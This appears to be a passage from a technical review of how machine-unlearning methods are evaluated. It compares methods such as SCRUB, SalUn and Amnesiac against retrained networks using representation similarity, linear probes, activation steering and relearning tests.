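Yong and colleagues treat a value outside the interval as evidence that the network differs from retrained ones. They do not treat a value inside it as proof that the data's influence is gone, because it shows only that no difference was found with this measure.

How the methods compare on membership score also depends on whether the goal is a low score or a match to retraining. The retrained network, which never saw an airplane, scored 26.3%. SCRUB's 40.2% is closer to that than Amnesiac's 4.2%, although Amnesiac's score is the lowest in the table.

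### SCRUB and Amnesiac

SCRUB shifted the mean airplane representation in nearly the same direction as retraining did. Its shift cosine was 0.925, just below the retrained networks' interval of 0.934 to 0.960, and the shift was 7% longer than the retraining shift. By these measures and the linear probe alone, SCRUB would seem to have reproduced retraining almost exactly.

SCRUB's CKA on airplanes was 0.517, lower than the original network's 0.580. CKA on airplanes ignores where the class as a whole lies, so a method can put the class in the right place and still score low if it arranges the members wrongly. SCRUB also moved the mean of the retained pictures 4.6 times as far as retraining did, in a partly opposite direction. A shift that large is unlikely to be noise, even though the network still classified 98.98% of the retained training pictures correctly.

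Amnesiac gives almost the reverse result. Its CKA with retrained networks on airplanes was 0.087, so its pattern of similarities among airplanes had almost nothing in common with theirs. Its mean shift was 1.61 times as long as the retraining shift, and the cosine between the two was 0.767, only slightly above the 0.71 that a method can get just by moving away from the old position. Anyone who took a large change in the features as evidence of erasure would prefer Amnesiac to SCRUB, even though a probe recovered far more of the airplanes from Amnesiac.

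Relearning complicates the comparison again. Once relearning had brought a network to 90% accuracy on test airplanes, Yong and colleagues also measured its accuracy on test pictures from the other classes.

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 35.89–57.71% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79.07–82.63% |
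| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 76.79–78.01% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | not applicable |

SSD and POUR-D show the clearest signs of retained information about airplanes. Both relearned airplanes sooner than any retrained network and kept more of their other abilities. SCRUB may have appeared to relearn quickly only because it began labeling every image "airplane". Amnesiac resisted relearning from five pictures, but a probe trained on all 5,000 could find most airplanes, so this resistance does not show that the information was absent. With only three runs per method, small differences in these counts mean little.

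### Where the mismatch lies

Yong and colleagues split each airplane's representation into a component along the retraining shift and a component perpendicular to it to locate the remaining mismatch. For every method, CKA was lower along the shift than perpendicular to it. This could be because one direction carries less information than hundreds, so they repeated the calculation with 100 random directions and with the 45 directions that connect pairs of retrained networks.

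For the original network and both versions of POUR, agreement along the retraining shift was lower than in either comparison, while agreement in the perpendicular part was higher than in either. Much of the mismatch in these networks was therefore along the retraining shift. SCRUB's mismatch was no more concentrated there than along a random direction, and Amnesiac and UNSIR had CKA values below 0.1 both along the shift and perpendicular to it. The paper's general conclusion that the mismatch has a structure fits POUR much better than it fits SCRUB, Amnesiac or UNSIR.

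The results also depended on layer depth. In the first three of the four layers examined, even the original network had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one, and the shift cosines stayed near zero. The methods differed clearly only at the penultimate layer, except that Boundary Shrink and UNSIR had already damaged earlier layers.

The gap between unlearning and retraining also appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, in a larger ResNet and in a small vision transformer. These tests used a single retrained reference, so they support the general pattern but don't show that each difference exceeds random variation. Some individual results changed. For example, SCRUB still classified 67.77% of the forget set correctly with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and its mean shift there pointed away from the retraining shift on both the forget and retain sets.

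### The effect of shared pretrained weights

The intervals in the main experiment may be narrow partly because all the CIFAR-10 networks started from the same weights, pretrained on CIFAR-100. This probably made the retrained networks agree more closely, so any difference between them and an unlearned network was easier to detect.

An experiment by Dolgova and colleagues offers some evidence for this. Independently retrained copies of ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, had high CKA with one another. CKA was much lower between retrained copies of ResNet-56, whose training recipe lists no pretraining. But the two networks also differ in architecture, optimiser and learning rate, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining.

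Pretraining is unlikely to explain the whole gap between unlearning and retraining. Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks did not start from pretrained weights, and the unlearned ones still had a much lower CKA on the forget set than the retrained reference. It is uncertain how wide the CIFAR-10 intervals would be if the networks had not started from the same pretrained weights. Yong and colleagues did not test this, though it would take little compute, since the ten reference networks took less than one GPU-hour in total. For now, their intervals describe only retraining from one particular set of pretrained weights.

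### How one training step exposes a hidden difference

Dolgova and colleagues show that a mismatch in the features can affect what the network does as soon as training resumes, which makes the mismatch matter more. They start with an unlearned and a retrained network that have identical outputs, keep the features fixed and update each head once on the same picture x_i.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores. It is the same for both networks because their outputs agree. A step of size η changes the class scores for another picture x_j by

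−η g [h(x_i) · h(x_j)].

The two networks' scores for x_j therefore move apart by η‖g‖ times the difference between their inner products for this pair of pictures. Summing the squared differences over all pairs gives the earlier result about inner-product matrices.

In the earlier example, the retrained network represented airplanes as (2,1,0) and the unlearned network represented them as (2,1,5), with identical outputs. The inner product of two such airplanes is 5 in the retrained network and 30 in the unlearned one, so one training step on a single airplane changes the scores of every other airplane six times as much in the unlearned network. An undetected residue can speed up relearning in this way.

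Rotating every feature vector, and the head to match, does not change any inner products. The two networks would then respond identically to the update, even though their features could have a cosine of 0. The result therefore distinguishes differences that affect later training of the head from differences in orientation, which the before-and-after cosine cannot do.

### When deletion makes a network learn something new

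Dolgova and colleagues constructed a case in which the retrained network lacks some of the original network's features but also has one that the original never had. This differs from how people often think of unlearning, as only removing features.

Each input in their example contains a number s and a pair (z₁, z₂). The label y, z₁ and z₂ are each 1 or −1. The number s is always a positive constant times y, so it is a shortcut to the label. The pair offers a harder rule, exclusive-or (XOR), in which the label depends on whether z₁ and z₂ have the same sign. In the retain set y equals z₁z₂, and in the forget set y equals −z₁z₂.

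Let the forget set be a fraction ε of the data. They multiply the pair by √ε in the retain set and by √(1 − ε) in the forget set, so its product has size ε in one and 1 − ε in the other. Averaged over all the data, the agreement between this product and the label is

(1 − ε)ε − ε(1 − ε) = 0.

If the forget set is 1% of the data, both terms are 0.0099 and cancel exactly, so the original network gets no useful signal from the pair and learns only the shortcut. Deleting the forget set removes the cancellation, however small ε is, and the pair becomes useful.

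The network has one linear term for the shortcut and squared terms that can represent the XOR rule. During retraining, the shortcut's weight grows additively, while the weights in the squared terms grow in proportion to their current size and eventually overtake it. Dolgova and colleagues prove that the shortcut's strength relative to the XOR feature then falls towards zero.

Unlearning with random labels does not reproduce this change. The ratio of shortcut strength to XOR strength approaches (1 − ε)/(2ε), which is 49.5 when 1% of the data is deleted. Adding fine-tuning on the retain set leads to the same ratio. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the same balance as retraining, but it can take nearly as long as retraining from scratch.

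The exact cancellation is artificial, and Dolgova and colleagues do not expect every deletion to change which features a network learns. But the example shows that successful unlearning cannot be defined in general as removing features. It also shows a limit of the before-and-after cosine, which would fall whether a network lost the shortcut, learned the XOR rule or changed in some unrelated way.

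### Measuring missing and left-over features

To test this in trained image classifiers, Dolgova and colleagues needed a measure that treats lost and extra features separately. They define a feature as a pattern of responses across pictures. They centre a network's representations, find the principal components, and record how strongly each picture activates each one. They group similar response patterns from 20 retrained networks and count each group as one feature, with a strength w equal to the average variance it accounts for, up to a constant.

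For every retrained feature, they look for the most similar response pattern in 20 unlearned networks. If ρ is the absolute correlation with the best match and γ is the level that counts as a full match, the penalty is

d = √(1 − min(1, ρ/γ)²).

The missing-feature score is the square root of Σ(wd)² divided by the square root of Σw², where w is a retrained feature's strength and d is its mismatch with the unlearned network. The score is 0 if every retrained feature has a full match and 1 if none has any match. Suppose retraining yields two features with strengths 3 and 4. If the unlearned network fully matches the first and has no match for the second, the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

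Swapping the roles of the two groups gives a score for features of the unlearned networks that retraining would not have produced. These features may be left over from the original networks, or the unlearning method may have created them. Comparing the unlearned networks with the original ones helps tell which.

CKA cannot make this separation because it is symmetric. Suppose the retrained network has features A and C, one unlearned network has only A, and another has A, C, D and E. If all the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, both unlearned networks have a CKA of 0.71 with the retrained network. The directional scores show that the first network differs only in lacking C, while the second differs only in having D and E.

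Dolgova and colleagues also found that CKA with a single reference can make unlearning look better than it is when retrained networks vary. On ResNet-56, an unlearning method called AMUN matched or slightly exceeded an independently retrained network in CKA with one retrained reference. Looking for features that recur across 20 networks reduces the influence of an unusual reference, but the matching rule is lenient because it takes the best match in the whole group. A feature counts as recovered even if only one of the 20 unlearned networks has it. The rule also doesn't penalize differences in strength once a feature has a full match.

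### Eight methods on a vision transformer

Dolgova and colleagues ran their main experiment with ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. They removed one class from each group, or 20% of the training data, and tested eight unlearning methods. Besides methods already described, these included Influence Unlearning, which estimates how the weights would change without the forget set; AMUN, which fine-tunes on slightly altered copies of the forgotten images; Representation Unlearning, which changes the features directly; and LTD, an earlier method from Dolgova and Stich.

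They then froze each network's features and trained a new linear head on Flowers-102, a dataset of flower pictures in 102 classes. The missing-feature score in the table comes from these pictures.

| Network | Forget accuracy | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | Missing-feature score | Flowers-102 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| Original | not listed | not listed | 0.049 | 89.71% |
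| Influence Unlearning | 100.0% | 86.7% | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation Unlearning | 2.8% | 70.6% | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| LTD | 0.0% | 65.9% | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 66.3% | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3% | 65.0% | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| AMUN | 2.1% | 65.4% | 0.151 | 78.00% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 65.1% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Across the eight methods, the correlation between the missing-feature score and flower accuracy is −0.89. It is still −0.81 without Influence Unlearning, which left the network almost unchanged. NegGrad+ is the main exception, with much better accuracy than expected from its score.

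Influence Unlearning also shows why the missing-feature score does not measure forgetting. It has the lowest score of any method but still recognises the entire forget set. A network that keeps everything will rarely lack a feature, so the missing-feature score needs to appear beside the extra-feature score.

Dolgova and colleagues combined the two scores and found that some methods stayed close to the original networks, while others moved far from them without approaching the retrained ones. On images in the forget set, no method came close to retraining. Retraining lost and gained features in comparable amounts. Representation Unlearning was closest to the retrained network on ordinary accuracy measures but had the largest combined mismatch on the forget set.

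The differences appeared in a relearning test, in which Dolgova and colleagues trained a new head on the retain set and half of the forgotten pictures, then tested it on the whole forget set. Among the methods that had changed the network substantially, those with a larger feature mismatch tended to have accuracies further from that of retraining, in either direction. Training a new head on only the retain set did not show these differences, because every method, including Influence Unlearning, then had a forget accuracy of 0.0%.

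Similar patterns appeared in ResNet-56 and in a test that deleted only 4.64% of CIFAR-100. The deleted images showed sea animals with blue borders and plants with green borders, so they shared a simple visual cue. On SVHN, most methods stayed close to the original network and differed too little from one another to be ranked.

### Correcting the mismatch

A correlation between missing features and poor transfer might have another cause, such as general damage to the network. Dolgova and colleagues therefore changed the features directly. They removed extra features from an unlearned network's representation, added the missing features' responses from a retrained network, then trained a new head. They did this in four steps, each correcting more of the measured mismatch.

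For SalUn, adding the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on Flowers-102 and on a collection of cat and dog breeds, but adding random responses did not. Correcting both kinds of mismatch also brought relearning closer to that of retrained networks. Removing the extra features and adding random responses helped too, though less. For AMUN, the targeted change brought relearning closer to that of retrained networks, while the random version moved it further away.

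This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but the random responses are a weak control. Dolgova and colleagues say they made these by projecting the unlearned network's own activations onto random directions. A linear head can already compute such projections, so they add little new information, whereas the targeted features add information from another network. A better control would add retrained features that the unlearned network already matched. If those helped much less than the targeted features, it would be clear that the benefit depends on which features were missing.

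### Whether retraining gives a single target

Using retrained networks as the reference assumes that retraining defines a sensible target. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that it often does not. Language models usually learn in stages, for example general text, then instructions, then safe behaviour. Two models that learned from the same data but went through these stages in a different order may respond differently to the same unlearning method.

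The proof is for linear regression with gradient ascent on the forget set. In the simplest case, a model has one weight and forgets one example with input x. Each step then multiplies the difference between two models' weights by 1 + 2ηx², where η is the step size. If x is 1 and η is 0.1, the difference grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and is about 38 times as large after 20 steps. Once the two models' predictions are far enough apart, they cannot both be close to the predictions of one retrained model.

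Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned five language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, placing the data to be forgotten first, second, third or last. The order changed the results of all three unlearning methods they tried. In two of the models, the effect of unlearning on accuracy in school-level mathematics varied by more than 20 percentage points. Forgetting was usually slowest when the model had learned the data last. In a smaller experiment with six training orders, the model suppressed only one wording of an unwanted answer under four of the orders and also suppressed a paraphrase under the other two.

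The theorem applies to methods that use only gradients from the forget set, so it does not cover SCRUB, NegGrad+, fine-tuning or SSD, which all use retained data. Yu and colleagues also did not measure how close each model came to a retrained one. They infer from how far apart the models moved that they cannot all match a single target. Each training order could be given its own retrained target, but in the linear case the unlearned models keep moving apart, so the distance between them would eventually exceed any fixed distance between those targets.

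Using a population of retrained networks addresses part of the objection, because it replaces the single target with a range. An unlearned network then fails only if it differs from retrained networks by more than they differ from one another. However, Yong and colleagues used the same recipe and pretraining for all ten networks, so their range covers random variation within that recipe but not the effects of other learning rates or orders of training. Varying those choices would widen the range, and some of the mismatches they detected might then fall inside it.

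The original network also varies between training runs. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, warn that the common practice of running an unlearning method several times from one trained network can give unrepresentative results. If the method is deterministic, every run returns the same network, and the repetition makes the result look more precise than it is. A fair comparison needs several original networks as well as several retrained ones.

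Retraining a large language model even once may take too much compute. If the forgotten data came only from a later fine-tuning stage, Yong and colleagues suggest repeating that stage without the data, starting from the released base model. This keeps the earlier training fixed and makes it practical to produce a set of reference models, but it cannot help when the data was part of pretraining.

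## Comparison with forget accuracy, probes and relearning

Behavioural tests measure what a network can still do with the forgotten data, not how far its activations have moved. They differ in how much of the network the tester may change. Forget accuracy leaves the network as it is, a probe replaces the head, steering alters activations while the network runs, and relearning updates the weights. Allowing more changes can reveal information that a stricter test misses. But it also makes it easier to put back information that unlearning had removed, so a successful recovery is weaker evidence that the information survived unlearning.

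### Forget accuracy

In class unlearning, high forget accuracy is clear evidence of failure, because a network retrained without the class scores zero on it, but low forget accuracy shows only that some part of the network's computation from image to label has changed.

Gao and colleagues tracked random-label unlearning of the airplane class on CIFAR-10. Forget accuracy dropped to nearly zero within the first few iterations, but the accuracy of a linear probe and of a nearest-class-mean classifier stayed almost level throughout.

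They trace this to a misalignment between the features and the head. After unlearning, the retained classes' weight vectors still pointed along their centred class means, as neural collapse predicts, but the forgotten class's weight vector had turned away from its mean. They also prove that gradient ascent on one class, combined with normal training on the others, has this effect if the features stay fixed. With m_k as the centred mean of the forgotten class and m_i as that of a retained class, the new weight vectors are

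w_k = −(1 − γ)m_k and w_i ∝ αm_i + βm_k,

where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose there are ten classes, the means have length 1, and α, β and γ are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5. A forgotten picture then scores −0.5 for its own class and 0.13 for every other class. A retained picture scores 0.58 for its own class, 0.06 for the forgotten class and −0.09 for the rest. The network gets every forgotten picture wrong and every retained picture right, although no feature has moved.

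Gao and colleagues' head-only experiment confirms that this is easy in practice. On CIFAR-10, all seven head-only methods brought forget accuracy to 0.01% or less, with accuracy on the other classes between 93.08% and 94.48%. Fine-tuning forgot better when it updated only the head than when it could update the whole network, which left forget accuracy at 47.67%. Because only the head changed, the before-and-after cosine is 1 in all seven cases. Low forget accuracy is therefore no reason to expect a low cosine.

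### Linear probes

A linear probe avoids the misalignment by discarding the old head. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on all the classes, including the forgotten one, and tested it on new pictures of the forgotten class. In the table of results, the first three columns show averages over ten choices of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, and the fourth shows averages over five CIFAR-100 classes. For the last column, they removed 20 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes at once.

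| Network | CIFAR-10: forget accuracy | CIFAR-10: probe | CIFAR-10: nearest mean | CIFAR-100: probe | Tiny ImageNet: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% | 93.99% | 75.00% | 66.08% |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 77.35% | 47.06% | 85.20% | 30.36% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.67% | 89.71% | 89.63% | 73.80% | 63.82% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00% | 67.09% | 52.00% | 67.20% | 54.68% |
| Subspace projection | 0.00% | 61.80% | 34.54% | 67.00% | 63.64% |
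| Random labels | 0.00% | 92.49% | 80.25% | 79.00% | 57.82% |
| SalUn | 0.00% | 92.57% | 93.70% | 77.80% | 56.52% |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 74.79% | 55.30% | 72.40% | 56.90% |
| UNSIR | 0.48% | 85.29% | 62.72% | 73.60% | 61.10% |

On CIFAR-10, the forgotten class was about as easy to find after unlearning with random labels or SalUn as it was in the original network, and about 15 points easier to find than after retraining. After NegGrad+, subspace projection or SCRUB, it was harder to find than after retraining.

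On CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the retrained network than on the original or any unlearned network. With only five classes of 100 test pictures each, the exact size of the gap is unreliable, but the gap has a plausible explanation. The original network probably clusters its training pictures more tightly than test pictures of the same class, so a probe fitted to the training pictures transfers imperfectly to the test pictures. The retrained network was not trained on any pictures of the class, so its features for the two sets should be alike.

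The Tiny ImageNet results are the strongest evidence that these methods hide a class without removing it. Every method left the forgotten classes 24 to 33 points easier to find than retraining did.

If the before-and-after cosine is 1 and the vectors have kept their lengths, the features are identical, and a probe will get the same result as on the original network. If the cosine is below 1, the probe's result may differ. *ESC*, by Lee, Park and colleagues, reports one of the few direct measurements of cosine similarity for an unlearning method. The method, also called ESC, finds the principal directions of the forget set's features, deletes the first few and projects every representation onto the rest. In the paper's demonstration, features of different classes in the original network had cosines above 0.5. After the edit, every cosine between original and edited features was below 0.35,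 even within the same class.

In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a new head recovered 8.53% of the forgotten training images after ESC, 41.28% after retraining and between 62% and 98% after the existing methods. Both the cosine and the probe accuracy are low after ESC, but perhaps for different reasons. Lee and colleagues do not centre the features before finding the directions, so the first direction probably lies close to the mean that all classes share. Deleting that direction would lower the cosine greatly, even if it did not distinguish the forgotten class.

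Gao and colleagues tried to prevent unlearning through changes to the head alone by setting each of its weight vectors to the centred class mean and recomputing it after every epoch. With this head, random labelling left a forget accuracy of 80.70% on CIFAR-10, compared with zero before. UNSIR did much better, with a forget accuracy of 12.91%, a probe accuracy of 31.16% and an accuracy of 91.79% on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy was still 85.71% for the random-label version and 84.68% for SalUn, which contradicts the paper's claim that such methods consistently leave less in the features than retraining does.

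### Head-only change and general collapse

Kim and colleagues removed 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, then tested its features on other datasets. They classified each picture by a vote among the five pictures whose features had the highest cosine similarity to its own. The table gives their results on a dataset of 200 bird species. Pseudo-labelling trains the network to classify each forgotten picture as the retained class to which the original network gave the highest probability. DUCK trains the network to move each forgotten picture's features towards the mean of the nearest wrong class.

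| Network | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Birds classified correctly | CKA with retrained, on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 0.821 |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 76.0% | 36.9% | 1.000 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 79.5% | 43.3% | 0.847 |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.6% | 39.0% | 0.832 |
| SCRUB | 1.1% | 67.3% | 42.2% | 0.638 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.4% | 10.4% | 0.098 |
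| Random labels | 6.3% | 14.3% | 8.0% | 0.058 |
| SalUn | 10.4% | 19.7% | 8.0% | 0.080 |

All nine methods they tested left the network more similar to the original than to the retrained one. They failed in two different ways.

Some unlearning methods changed little besides the head, the model's last layer. Pseudo-labelling had a forget accuracy of 1.0%, but its features were as good for classifying birds as the original model's. Kim and colleagues also applied the methods to the last layer alone, and the features and accuracy were often close to those of the full versions. They argue that changing the head is the easiest way to satisfy a loss defined on the outputs. Lee and colleagues came to the same view after finding that the head accounted for most of the change in weights in every method they measured.

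Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn instead damaged the whole network. Kim and colleagues blame objectives such as gradient ascent, which can keep increasing the error without limit. That does not explain the damage from random labels, which use an ordinary training loss. A likelier cause is that this version of random labelling trained only on the forget set, with labels that contradicted the existing features. Pseudo-labelling also trained only on the forget set, but its labels fitted the features and it did little damage.

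General collapse is a serious problem for any measure of distance from the original network. Kim and colleagues suggest that CKA with the original network could indicate the degree of unlearning when no retrained network is available. By that measure, the three collapsed networks would count as the most thoroughly unlearned.

Kim and colleagues' comparison with retraining also has a weakness. They multiply the CKA with the retrained network by 1 minus the gap in nearest-neighbour accuracy, averaging both over three datasets. The original network, before any unlearning, would score 0.81 on this measure. Most of the methods did no better, and only pseudo-labelling (0.84) and DUCK (0.85) clearly beat it. The original network scores well because ImageNet has many similar classes, so removing 100 at random leaves close substitutes for most of them. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed 100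 to 300 classes chosen to resemble the test dataset. As the number grew, pseudo-labelling and DUCK fell further short of retraining in their features, but their output scores stayed high.

### Similarity and recoverability in the same networks

In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati and colleagues measured layer-wise CKA and recoverability on the same ResNet-18 networks. After random-label unlearning, with or without SalUn's selection of weights, the first three stages remained very similar to the original, but the last stage changed substantially.

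Before unlearning began, the last two stages and the head accounted for about 92% of the squared gradient for the forget set on CIFAR-10, and about 95% for the retain set. Almost any further training of this network would therefore concentrate change in the late layers, so this pattern is not a sign of forgetting.

The forgotten class also remained easy to recover despite the change in the last stage. On CIFAR-10, a probe recovered 98.0% of the forgotten class after SalUn and 91.8% after retraining. Habbati and colleagues also tested prototype recovery, which averages the features of five forgotten images and classifies other images by their distance from that average. It recovered 93.2% after SalUn, 41.5% after retraining and 25.5% from an untrained network.

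On CIFAR-100, only the probe showed a difference between SalUn and retraining. Prototype recovery was 25.5% after both, while the probe recovered 92.5% after SalUn and 87.4% after retraining.

To find out why, Habbati and colleagues froze the last stage and the head and let unlearning change only the earlier layers. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4%. On CIFAR-100, the probe recovered 92.2%, about the same as after SalUn, but prototype recovery was 59.0%, much closer to the original network's 67.9%. Updating the last stage had moved the class's prototype, making it as hard to use as in a retrained network, without making the class harder to separate. A geometric measure can therefore match its value for a retrained network while a linear classifier can still separate the class.

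Cosines within a single network were more informative in this study. The silhouette score compares how close a picture is to its own class with how close it is to the nearest other class. It is near 1 for a compact, separate class and near 0 for one that overlaps its neighbours. On CIFAR-10, the forgotten class scored 0.62 after SalUn, within the original network's range of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, but −0.09 after retraining.

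### Objections to probes

One objection to probes is that they may learn the task instead of reading an answer that the features already contain. With 512 features and a constant, a linear classifier can fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 513 pictures, for almost any arrangement of their feature vectors. Perfect accuracy on so few training pictures is therefore no evidence that the features contain the answer.

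Testing the probe on pictures it has not seen removes much of this problem, and control tasks help with the rest. A control task keeps the features and the probe but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. If the probe does nearly as well on these, its success comes from its own flexibility. Probing an untrained network is another useful control, because it shows how much the probe can get from the raw structure of the pictures. For class unlearning, one could also test a class that neither network trained on, such as zebras. If the probe identifies zebras as easily as the forgotten airplanes, the result shows only that the features are good for telling classes apart.

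The other common objection is that high probe accuracy may reflect general features. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Models Truly Forget?*, addressed this by reporting the gap in probe accuracy between the unlearned and retrained networks. They trained probes on seven datasets to separate the forgotten class from everything else. Even in networks retrained without that class, accuracy ranged from about 54% to 83%, so an unlearned network's probe accuracy means little on its own.

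The gap can also mislead if the network has collapsed. On CIFAR-10, UNSIR's probe accuracy was 13.3 points below the retrained network's, which looks like very thorough removal, but its accuracy on the retained classes was only 23.3%, compared with 89.7% after retraining.

Probes are much less useful for record unlearning. When Yu, Zeng and colleagues removed a random 5% or 10% of the records, probes trained to pick out the forgotten ones were right about half the time in every network, including the retrained one. This was true even of fine-tuning, which had left whole classes easy to find. The features apparently contain no linear signal of which records the network trained on, so a probe's failure to find the forgotten ones is not evidence about how well the unlearning method worked.

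### Steering the activations

Steering changes a network's activations at one layer and lets the remaining layers run as usual. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used steering to test 12 unlearning methods, including retraining, on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The model was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

To decide what to change, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. They picked the features that best indicated each class, 20 per class for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNette. Deleting the 20 bird features from the original network lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer, and barely affected the other classes.

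They then tried to restore the forgotten class. If a feature has the value z_o in the original network and z_u in the unlearned one for the same picture, steering replaces z_u with

z_u + α(z_o − z_u).

Setting α to 1 would copy the original value, but Jang and colleagues set it to 10. A feature with a value of 2 in the original network and 0.5 in the unlearned one would therefore become 15.5. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class after steering at layer 8 or layer 10.

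| Method | CIFAR-10: before steering | CIFAR-10: layer 8 | CIFAR-10: layer 10 | ImageNette: layer 8 | ImageNette: layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.00% | 95.70% | 99.40% | 43.44% | 98.97% |
| Random labels | 0.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 4.30% | 99.76% |
| SCRUB | 6.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.26% | 95.87% |
| SalUn | 0.00% | 63.30% | 96.30% | 33.17% | 100.00% |
| UNSIR | 0.00% | 38.50% | 86.70% | 20.76% | 82.34% |
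| Bad Teacher | 9.50% | 0.50% | 0.00% | 2.86% | 1.19% |
| CF-k | 12.20% | 0.10% | 27.20% | 0.00% | 0.24% |
| EU-k | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress the class without deleting it. However, steering takes its values from the original network, so the test supplies information about each picture. A successful restoration therefore shows that the later layers still respond to the bird features, but not that the unlearned network computes those features by itself.

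The retrained network started from the pretrained weights and was trained without any CIFAR-10 birds, but steering at layer 10 made it classify 99.40% of CIFAR-10 birds correctly. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features inherited from pretraining. That probably explains why the network has bird features, but not why it gives them the label "bird", which it was never trained to use. Perhaps training on the other nine classes turned the weight vector for "bird" away from all of their features. An extreme activation unlike any of those classes might then score highest for "bird". Steering unrelated features by the same amount would test this.

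A failure to restore the class is ambiguous too. Jang and colleagues describe EU-k as effective deletion because its accuracy stays at 0%, but EU-k changes only the last k layers. If the steered layer comes before them, z_o and z_u are equal and the formula adds nothing, however much that layer still encodes about birds. So if the before-and-after cosine is 1 at the steered layer, the 0% is not evidence of deletion. Jung and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt deletion, since their linear map recovered nearly all the forgotten pictures after both EU-k and Bad Teacher, though in a different architecture.

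The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its settings, and, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge, it can extract features even from a network with random weights.

### Relearning

Relearning gives the tester the most freedom of these tests. If forget accuracy recovers much faster than it does in a retrained network, that suggests the weights still held something useful. Slow recovery is harder to interpret because general damage to the network or an unsuitable learning rate may also cause it.

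In image classifiers, brief fine-tuning is often too weak a test. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that one epoch on a few forgotten pictures recovered little accuracy, even though the forgotten class still formed a cluster in the features. The paper proposes an attack that uses the cluster directly. It averages the features of a few forgotten pictures into a prototype p and turns p into new head weights. This works because

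−‖h − p‖² = 2p · h − ‖p‖² − ‖h‖²,

and the last term is the same for every class. Choosing the nearest prototype is therefore equivalent to using a linear head with weights 2p and constant −‖p‖². Although the paper calls this relearning, it changes only the head, so it is closer to a probe.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) ran the prototype attack on both retrained and unlearned networks. On CIFAR-10, the attack recovered an average of 65.86% of the forgotten class from retrained networks, but only 23.73% from networks unlearned with SCRUB. It also recovered more from retrained networks than from SCRUB networks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. SCRUB's 23.73% therefore doesn't by itself show that traces of the deleted data remain.

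Gao and colleagues reject relearning time as a measure because accuracy on forgotten data recovers so easily. That is a good argument against using the absolute time, but not against comparing it with a retrained network's. The result of that comparison can vary by dataset. *UNO* (2025) trained both unlearned and retrained image generators for 50 steps on 20 forgotten examples. Every unlearned generator then produced fewer forgotten images than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces.

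Relearning results also depend on the training settings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that relearning with one common optimiser recovered nothing from any of the language models it tested, while relearning with another recovered a good deal, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence of removal.

A high before-and-after cosine should usually go with fast relearning, because only the head has to change back, but a low cosine does not imply slow relearning. Dolgova and colleagues' result on a single training step shows that the head's response depends on the inner products between the pictures' feature vectors. These can stay the same even if every vector rotates.

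### When the score and the behaviour disagree

A high cosine with a low forget accuracy shows where the change took place. If the penultimate features are identical before and after unlearning, the method worked entirely through the head, and the class is still present in the features without any need to train a probe to check. If the score is only close to 1, the shared mean may be responsible, so the score has to be compared with the mismatched-picture baseline first.

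A low similarity score is poor evidence of erasure if a probe identifies the forgotten class more easily than it does after retraining. Yu, Zeng and colleagues' results on chest X-rays include an example, although they measured CKA instead of cosine similarity. Boundary Unlearning, which shifts the decision boundary, and UNSIR both had a forget accuracy of zero, and their CKA with the original network was similar (0.957 and 0.954). But a probe identified the forgotten class with 94.7% accuracy after Boundary Unlearning and 77.2% after UNSIR, compared with 79.2% after retraining. The retrained network's CKA with the original was 0.981, so Boundary Unlearning changed the features more than retraining did but left the class easier to identify. In such a case, the probe result should take precedence because it is direct evidence that the information is available.

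A high cosine similarity is compatible with a probe accuracy near that of retraining. Retraining itself may change the features little, as it did on the X-rays, or the unlearning method may have removed a direction that accounted for little of the vectors' length.

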